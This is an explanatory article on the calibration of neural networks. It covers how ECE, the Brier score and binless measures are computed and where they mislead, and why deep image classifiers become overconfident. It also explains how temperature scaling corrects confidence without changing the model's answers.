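# Calibration of Neural Networks: Model Size, Architecture and Preference Fine-Tuning

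## What calibration means and how it is measured

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence means the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. If a calibrated model gives many answers 80% confidence each, about 80% of them are right. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the standard calibration plots back to tables that meteorologists made around 1920 to compare forecast chances of rain with the rain that fell.

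Research on neural network calibration took its present shape when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that deep image classifiers were more confident than accurate. Their concern was practical. When a self-driving car's camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, the car should rely more on its other sensors, and when a diagnostic network has low confidence, a doctor should take over the case. Both safeguards fail if the network's confidence is wrong. Researchers later reported that large language models were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after further training to produce responses that people like. Whether calibration is separate from capability, so that engineers can restore it without making a model more capable, depends partly on how it is measured, and the usual measurements are less reliable than the decimal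 places in published tables suggest.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each option a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The option with the largest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. On a question with four options, logits of 3.3, 0, 0 and 0 give the leading option a probability of 0.9. Lowering the leading logit to 1.5 reduces that probability to 0.6. Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence by dividing all the logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change the answer.

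Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This definition covers only the option the model chose. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one that covers the whole list of probabilities. For example, among all questions where the model gives its four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, those options must be correct with exactly those frequencies. There is rarely enough data to check this when there are many options, so most work on neural networks considers only the chosen option. Under either definition, calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on arithmetic, and one that was well calibrated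 in testing can become poorly calibrated under a distribution shift (a difference between the data used for testing and the data met in use).

### Three ways to read confidence from a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and produces a base model. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference fine-tuning moves it towards responses that people or a learned judge prefer. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the score of a reward model trained on human preferences, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

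Such a model has no single number that is plainly its confidence in an answer. Researchers use three.

**Token probability** is the probability the model gives the token that stands for its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, label the options of a multiple-choice question with letters and read off the probability of each letter. They found poorer calibration when the model had to write the option out in full, which splits the probability between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For open questions, they let the model propose an answer, show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "True".

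**Stated confidence** is what the model writes, in words or as a percentage, when asked how sure it is. Researchers can measure it without access to the model's internal probabilities, and it doesn't necessarily match them.

**Sampled-answer confidence** is the share of a model's responses to the same question that give its most common answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many responses to each question without altering the model's sampling distribution. They use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and then mark the most common answer right or wrong. The second model's grouping mistakes affect the result, and with ten samples the confidence can only change in steps of 0.1.

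A model can be calibrated by one of these readings and badly miscalibrated by another, so a claim that a language model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies the reading.

### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are right, for an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 are right, for an accuracy of 0.55. Its average confidence is 0.78 and its overall accuracy is 0.70, so it is overconfident by 0.08.

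A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points would all lie on the diagonal. This model's two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.55), lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so Guo and colleagues place a histogram of confidences above it.

Real classifiers produce a different confidence for nearly every input, so the analyst sorts answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

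$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

In this example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root, which gives √0.007, or about 0.084. The two results are close because the gaps are similar in size. For a model that is perfectly calibrated on 90 answers and off by 0.5 on the other ten, ECE is 0.05 and RMS calibration error is 0.158. Some papers also report maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 in the first example.

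A model can have zero error on all of these measures even if its confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to check. If a model gives the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, with a confidence of 0.7 on every one, every calibration error is zero, but the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The ability to do so is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The original model has an AUROC of 0.643, and the model that always gives 0.7 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. Replacing the original model's confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.98 leaves its AUROC at 0.643 but makes its overconfidence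 far worse.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, they score 0.16 and 0.36. The Brier score over the 100 answers is 0.202.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, write out how this number splits. With $a(c)$ for the accuracy among answers of confidence $c$,

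$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(a(c) - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a(c)\,(1 - a(c))\right].$$

The calibration term is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.007, which is the square of the RMS calibration error. The other term, refinement, is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.195. Refinement is what would remain after perfectly correcting the confidences, from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.55. It shrinks when the model gets more answers right, or when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

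So calibration error accounts for very little of this model's Brier score. The model that always gives 0.7 has a calibration term of zero but a Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than the miscalibrated original's. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration fixes on one model, where it may isolate calibration, but call it misleading for comparing different models, because a more accurate model can score better through refinement alone.

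The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. For the 60 answers of which 80% are right, the expected score is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.8 and rises to 0.17 at either 0.7 or 0.9. Plain absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value for the same answers is 0.32 at a confidence of 0.8 but only 0.20 at a confidence of 1, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to state complete certainty even though 20% of the answers are wrong.

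The other common proper scoring rule is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Most classifiers and language models are trained to minimize it. When it is used to score the confidence that each of the 100 answers is right, the log loss is 0.604, of which 0.029 is the calibration part and 0.575 is the remainder. Berta and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that every proper scoring rule splits this way. They also define the calibration part, equivalently, as how much the best possible correction of the confidences would reduce the loss. For the Brier score, that reduction is 0.202 − 0.195 = 0.007, the same as before.

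### Why the same model can get different numbers

In practice, the 100 answers above are a sample, though the discussion so far has treated them as the full population. The ECE of a sample depends on choices unrelated to the model.

ECE can depend on the number of bins. Putting all 100 answers in one bin leaves it at 0.08, because the model is overconfident in both groups. But if 26 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 22, the model would have been underconfident in that group by 0.05. Two bins would still give an ECE of 0.08, while a single bin would give 0.04, because the gaps partly cancel. Very narrow bins can make ECE too high. If the confidences in the original example differed very slightly and each answer had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and ECE would rise to 0.352. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would score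 about 0.30.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the usual 15 bins were too few for some of its models and underestimated their calibration error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the number of test examples. The error in the estimate shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

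Sample size affects ECE even with sensible bins. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 0.9 to 60 answers and 0.6 to 40 would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, by chance alone. Because ECE takes absolute values, accuracy above confidence in one bin cannot offset accuracy below confidence in another, so chance can only raise the model's estimated ECE above its true value of zero.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so they built artificial data for which it was known. They fitted smooth curves to the distribution of confidences and to the relation between confidence and accuracy in the outputs of ten image classifiers, then drew samples from those curves. With 15 bins, ECE was most biased for the models closest to perfectly calibrated, which is a problem because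 researchers use ECE to judge methods for improving calibration. In a related simulation, detecting a true error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500 examples, as in many question sets for language models, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

The type of bin also affects the estimate. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. Image classifiers give most of their answers very high confidence, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and leave the others with few answers and noisy estimates. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins on all three image datasets they tried. They also proposed increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises with confidence from each bin to the next. When they used each estimate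 to choose among three repair methods for the ten networks, they chose the best method for three networks with standard ECE and for seven with their own estimate. They used their fitted curves to determine which method was best, so the comparison depends on those curves being accurate.

ECE also depends on which options are scored. If each of the 100 questions has four options, and the model splits its leftover probability evenly among the three it rejects, then each rejected option gets 0.033 on the 60 confident questions and is correct 6.7% of the time. On the other 40, each rejected option gets 0.133 and is correct 15% of the time. Scored over all 400 options, ECE is 0.04, half its value for the chosen answers alone. Kadavath and colleagues plot all options in their charts but use only the top one for ECE, and note that this makes their ECE larger. The Brier score also varies, from 0.202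 for the chosen answers alone to 0.469 when the squared errors are summed over the four options and 0.117 when they are averaged, as in the general formula in Ren and colleagues.

The name ECE does not always refer to the same measure. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues plot a root-mean-square error under that label in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*. They also define a variant that compares the bin's accuracy with each answer's confidence instead of the bin's average confidence. With all 100 answers in one bin, that variant gives 0.16, while ordinary ECE gives 0.08.

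| Work | Source of the confidence | How it computes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Softmax probability of the top class | 15 equal-width bins, absolute gaps |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probability of the top option | 10 equal-mass bins, absolute gaps |
| Karandikar and colleagues | Softmax probability of the top class | Equal-mass bins, root-mean-square gaps |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Agreement among sampled answers | SmoothECE, without bins |

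We therefore can't tell much about which model is better calibrated from an ECE of 0.05 in one of these papers and 0.03 in another. Comparisons within one paper, using the same questions and settings, are much more reliable, but bias can still distort them because it depends on how a model's confidences are distributed.

### Measures that avoid bins

Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, call ECE by far the most common calibration measure in the literature. They study its discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in predictions can change ECE a lot, which no amount of data fixes. For example, if half of a large set of yes-or-no events happen and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If the probability then changes to 0.501 for the events that happen and 0.499 for those that do not, every event at 0.501 happens and none at 0.499 does. The exact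 ECE rises to 0.499, although no prediction moved by more than 0.001. With binning, the jump appears only when a small change moves predictions across a bin's edge. Błasiok and Nakkiran built an example in which no prediction moved by more than 0.05, but ECE with 20 bins went from 0.06 to 0.31.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes judging such cases by how far, on average, the predictions would have to move to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example just given, that distance is tiny. By the paper's standard, a good calibration measure is small when this distance is small and large when it is large.

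SmoothECE, the measure Błasiok and Nakkiran propose, meets that condition. It averages the residuals (outcome minus confidence) of answers with nearby confidence, using a bell curve to give closer answers more weight, then adds up the absolute values of these averages across the confidence scale. A wider curve lets more residuals of opposite sign cancel, so the total never rises as the width grows. Exactly one width equals the total it produces, and SmoothECE uses that width, so the user has nothing to tune. In the 100-answer example, the confidence is off in the same direction in both groups, so nothing cancels at any width and SmoothECE is 0.08, the same as ECE.

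However, SmoothECE determines the distance from calibration only loosely. If that distance is $d$, SmoothECE lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, so a value of 0.08 is compatible with any distance from 0.0016 to 0.16. Błasiok and Nakkiran also concede that ordinary bins, properly aligned, work well when a forecaster uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, which would include a language model that states its confidence in round percentages. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the smoothed plots leave out sharpness, roughly how informative the confidences are, and shows that this makes some repair methods hard to tell apart. The name is also easily confused with others, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different "Smooth ECE" with a fixed width of 0.01 and a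 separate "smooth calibration error".

In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) plot the running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, which avoids having to choose a bin or kernel width.

The newest alternative, V-ECE, treats calibration error as the reduction in loss that a perfect correction would achieve. Berta and colleagues fit a correction on part of the data and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. They designed the loss so that the reduction from a perfect correction equals the average absolute gap. An imperfect correction achieves only part of that reduction, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. The same method can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In the altered example with 26 right answers among the 40, it would give 0.06 of one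 and 0.02 of the other, while ECE gives only the total, 0.08.

They tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, with artificial labels drawn from a known calibration curve. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated calibration error in 69 to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE on the absolute gap. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true value for the absolute gap but only 37% for squared error. The classifiers used tabular data and many were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the ranking may not hold for a badly overconfident image network or language model.

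## How deep image classifiers were found to be overconfident (2005–2017)

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier and found that neural networks were among the few with well-calibrated probabilities before any correction. They used eight yes-or-no problems, including letter recognition, two medical data sets and one from a particle accelerator, and trained every model on 4,000 cases. On reliability diagrams with ten bins, the networks' points lay close to the diagonal. Two other popular methods, boosted trees and support vector machines, gave probabilities too close to the middle of the scale.

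Those diagrams show neural networks at their best, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted, for each problem, the one with the best calibration before or after correction. They also compared models chosen by their scores on 1,000 held-out cases, measuring squared error and log loss on much larger test sets. In that comparison, correcting the probabilities helped boosted trees and support vector machines a great deal but made the neural networks worse.

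### LeNet and ResNet

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues got a very different result with image classifiers. Their main illustration compares LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. Both are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns. They were trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and tested on another 10,000. The table adds some of the group's results on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and SVHN (images of house numbers).

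| Network | Data | Test error | ECE | ECE as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 11% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 59% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 19% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 74% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 22.31% | 5.48% | 25% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | SVHN | 1.98% | 0.44% | 22% |

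On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made far fewer mistakes than LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as high. With 10,000 test images, a difference that large can't be an artefact of binning.

The last column is useful because confidence can't go above 100%, so a network that is wrong 2% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 percentage points on average. The ResNet's ECE of 4.60% on CIFAR-10 is about three quarters of the most that uniform overconfidence could produce at that error rate. Guo and colleagues similarly note that a low ECE on SVHN mostly reflects a low error rate. They also found miscalibration in networks that classify text, so the problem wasn't confined to images or to one architecture.

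### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

LeNet and the ResNet differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Guo and colleagues therefore varied four properties one at a time.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) varied depth in a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and width (the number of filters per layer) in a 14-layer ResNet, both on CIFAR-100. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, even though the larger networks could classify more accurately. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

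Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network to keep their distribution stable during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both high and low learning rates.

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. In the 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone would therefore have produced a poorly calibrated network. The trend toward less weight decay made this worse, as the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

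Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", only that greater capacity and weaker regularization (restraints on fitting the training data too closely) are closely related to miscalibration. Their caution seems right. Changing one setting at a time gives good evidence about the networks they changed, but they changed only a few, and the experiments don't show how each setting affects calibration. The batch normalization result is the hardest to interpret. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that Guo and colleagues left it unexplained, but supports their weight decay result with its own observation that networks with large weights tended to be less calibrated.

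### Why training keeps raising confidence

Their explanation for the effect of capacity starts from the training loss, log loss (also called cross-entropy). The loss for each training image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network classifies an image correctly when the correct class has the largest probability, but the loss reaches zero only at $p = 1$.

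In the four-option question from the previous section, the logits are 3.3, 0, 0 and 0. The first option has a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.105 if that option is correct. Doubling every logit raises the probability to 0.996 and cuts the loss to 0.004, while the answer stays the same. A network can double its logits by doubling the weights and any constants in its last layer. Once it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, scaling up the logits is an easy way to reduce the loss further, though the loss never reaches zero. Larger networks reach this stage more readily because they can more easily fit the whole training set.

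On the training images, the extra confidence is justified, because the network gets them all right. On new images it isn't. Suppose a two-class network gets every training image right and, for simplicity, has the same confidence on every image. It is tested on 100 new images at three points in training:

| Confidence | Wrong test images | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
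| 0.9 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.010 | 0.378 | 0.07 |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.554 | 0.079 |

From the first row to the second, the network becomes more accurate, but its test loss rises because excess confidence outweighs the gain in accuracy. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss on each correct answer by about 0.1 but raises it on each wrong one by 2.3. Raising confidence again to 0.999 lowers the loss on each correct answer by less than 0.01 and adds another 2.3 on each wrong one. If the network in the second row had used a confidence of 0.92, matching its accuracy, its test loss would have been 0.279, lower than in the first row.

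Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test loss both dropped sharply when they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test loss then rose, a sign of overfitting, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the later training made the network more accurate but its probabilities worse.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and examined the test images it classified correctly separately from those it misclassified. After epoch 150, the average test loss and ECE both rose markedly. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the rise in average loss came entirely from the misclassified ones. The network was becoming more confident in its predictions on both groups.

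They then tested the role of weight growth by changing the loss. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and $\gamma$ is a positive number chosen in advance, so images the network already classifies correctly and confidently count for much less. With focal loss, the last layer's weights ended up smaller than with log loss, the loss on misclassified test images rose much less, and calibration was better. This is stronger evidence for the role of weight growth than the training curves alone, though focal loss changes more about training than the size of the weights.

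*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when a linear classifier can separate the training data without error, the overall size of its weights grows without limit under gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. This growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the direction of the weights converges. If the classifier with that final direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss also eventually grows at least logarithmically.

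In the same paper, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization behaved much as the theory predicts. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

The paper describes the rising loss as a sign of growing weights, not of a worse model. That is reasonable for someone who needs only the predicted classes, but a doctor who uses the model's confidence to decide which diagnoses to check would be worse off with the model from epoch 4,000. If the main fault is the overall scale of the logits, though, it should be easy to correct. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce their CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

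Stopping training earlier is a less satisfactory remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the version of their log-loss network with the lowest validation ECE, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the validation loss of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 into calibration and refinement parts and found that the two were lowest at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest total loss, which practitioners commonly choose, was therefore not the best for either.

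### Are bigger networks worse calibrated?

The 2017 evidence that deeper and wider networks are worse calibrated came from ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a small data set that the networks went through hundreds of times. Size is a poor guide to calibration when the training data also differ, although people often summarize the findings as showing that bigger networks are worse calibrated. In the same study, a 152-layer ResNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images had a third of the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images.

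Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested the role of data by holding the network fixed. They trained one copy of a small vision transformer, a later kind of image classifier, to tell cars from trucks using the same 10,000 images 100 times, and another using a million different images once each, so both had the same amount of training. The copy trained on fresh images kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less. The copy trained on repeated images was just as well calibrated early on, when its test error was still above 20%, but then it memorized its training set and became overconfident, until its ECE was close to its test error.

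Carrell and colleagues propose, from this and similar runs with several other architectures, that a network is usually calibrated on its own training data, and that the difference between its test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between its test and training error. A large network with enough data can then be well calibrated, while a small one that memorizes a tiny data set may be poorly calibrated. The rule is empirical, and they say it doesn't always hold. They also trained on synthetic images and without data augmentation (altering training images to add variety), and leaving out augmentation makes memorization easier. But *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports the same split between training and test calibration. With Muon, a recent training algorithm, training ECE dropped almost to zero while test ECE stayed high.

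Training length can affect calibration even when the model and the data stay the same. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples and labels that are partly random. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. If it is trained to convergence, its loss is unbounded and its calibration error doesn't shrink. Their measure is stricter than ECE because it compares the prediction for each input with that input's true probability. The ideal stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the result is more useful for explaining miscalibration than for fixing it.

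Memorization can't be the only cause of overconfidence, however. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the correct form and far more examples than parameters. Random variation in the sample leaves the fitted weights pointing in a slightly wrong direction, so the true probabilities are closer to one half than the predicted ones. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization. The result is compatible with the good calibration of logistic regression in 2005, since at least five of the eight problems had more than 60 training cases per input attribute, which would make the effect small.

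Tao, Zhu and colleagues ran the broadest test of how size itself affects calibration in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), which covers 117,702 trained convolutional networks. Most of these came from training 32,768 designs, which differ only in the number of filters in each layer, on each of three data sets. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few size groups, then improved as the networks grew further. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got worse with size, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3% to 8% as the layers widened. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier work found a simpler pattern because researchers tend to study only architectures that perform well.

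The slogan holds for wider networks on the harder data set but not on the easier one. All these networks were convolutional. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later tested the slogan on newer families of image classifiers.

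## Temperature scaling: what it changes and what it leaves alone

Temperature scaling corrects a trained classifier's confidence with a single number, the temperature $T$. An engineer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not see in training, runs the network on them and records the logits. A search then finds the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on those examples:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T > 0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i; T), \qquad p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

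Here $y_i$ is the correct option for example $x_i$. After fitting $\hat{T}$, the engineer divides the logits for every new input by $\hat{T}$ before applying the softmax. The network's weights do not change.

If a question has three options with logits of 4, 2 and 0, then at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the first option has a probability of 54.6/62.99 = 0.867. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probability falls to 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Higher temperatures move this probability closer to one third, and temperatures below 1 move it towards 1.

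The two-class network from the previous section had a confidence of 0.99 on every image but got only 92 of 100 right. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and a confidence of 0.99 means a gap of ln 99, or 4.60. A confidence of 0.92 needs a gap of 2.44, so the best temperature is the ratio of the two gaps, about 1.88.

The best temperature is easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the loss expected if the scaled probabilities were the true ones. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimizer, which took a fraction of a second. They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it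 to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier, $1/T$, to test whether forecasts were too extreme or not extreme enough.

A chatbot's temperature setting also divides the logits, but it does so at every token, and users adjust it by hand to vary the text. A higher temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly for a single choice, but it may not for a whole text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model whose output becomes more predictable as the temperature rises over part of its range.

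### The answers stay the same, but their order by confidence may not

For any two options $i$ and $j$ of the same question,

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}.$$

This ratio is above 1 exactly when $z_i > z_j$, for any positive $T$. Scaling therefore keeps the options of a question in the same order, so the model gives the same answer and its accuracy cannot change. In Guo and colleagues' results, all 19 networks have the same test error before and after scaling.

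Temperature scaling also preserves all the information in the full list of probabilities, because raising the scaled probabilities to the power $T$ and making them add up to one again restores the originals. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of repair methods, explains that a correction that can be undone in this way leaves refinement unchanged, so any improvement in an expected proper score, such as the log loss or the Brier score over all options, is an improvement in calibration. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the test log loss of the 110-layer ResNet from 1.498 to 1.044 without changing any answers, which is direct evidence that calibration can improve a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

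The effect on discrimination is less simple, because discrimination depends on how confidence in the chosen answer ranks different questions. With two options, temperature scaling preserves that ranking, since it divides every question's gap between the two logits by the same number. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that decide whether to flag content, found that a single temperature cut the ECE of the models' token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ranking of items by confidence and the rates of false alarms and misses did not change.

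With more than two options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions the model answers with higher confidence. Suppose one ten-option question has logits of 1, 0 and eight at −10, and another has 3.5 and nine zeros. At a temperature of 1, the top option's probability is about 0.73 for the first question and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, it is about 0.61 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

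| Question | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 and eight at −10 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| 3.5 and nine zeros | 0.786 | 0.390 |

The model starts out more confident on the second question but ends up much less confident on it than on the first. In the first question, only one alternative to the leading option has substantial probability, and it gains a little from the higher temperature. In the second, nine unlikely alternatives all gain at once, and their combined probability grows from 21% to 61%.

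In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot study models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They find that corrections like temperature scaling rarely change the ranking of answers by confidence enough to matter. But in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), an unusually high temperature of about 15 changed the ranking enough to lower the AUROC of a softmax-based confidence score from 0.841 to 0.789. Changing the ranking can also help. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) builds sets of labels meant to contain the right one with high probability, and these sets were smaller after temperature scaling. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) picks the temperature that ranks answers best, ignoring log loss.

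A hospital that reviews the least confident 10% of a network's diagnoses will review nearly the same ones after temperature scaling. If it instead reviews every diagnosis with a confidence below 80%, the number of diagnoses it reviews could change a lot.

### Guo and colleagues' comparison of repair methods

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections, all fitted on held-out data. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it fits the bin boundaries as well as the values, and the corrected value never falls as the original rises. With more than two classes, both methods correct each class separately and then rescale the results to add up to one. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and added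 constant. Matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones.

| Method | CIFAR-100 ResNet, ECE | CIFAR-100 ResNet, test error | CIFAR-10 ResNet, ECE | ImageNet ResNet, ECE | Reuters, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.53% | 27.83% | 4.60% | 5.48% | 0.85% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 0.83% | 1.86% | 0.91% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 0.88% | 2.23% | 0.66% |
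| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 1.00% | did not converge | 1.58% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 0.58% | 4.36% | 1.75% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 0.81% | 4.77% | 1.15% |

The three ResNets are the ones in the previous section's table. Reuters is a set of news articles that a small text network classified into eight topics.

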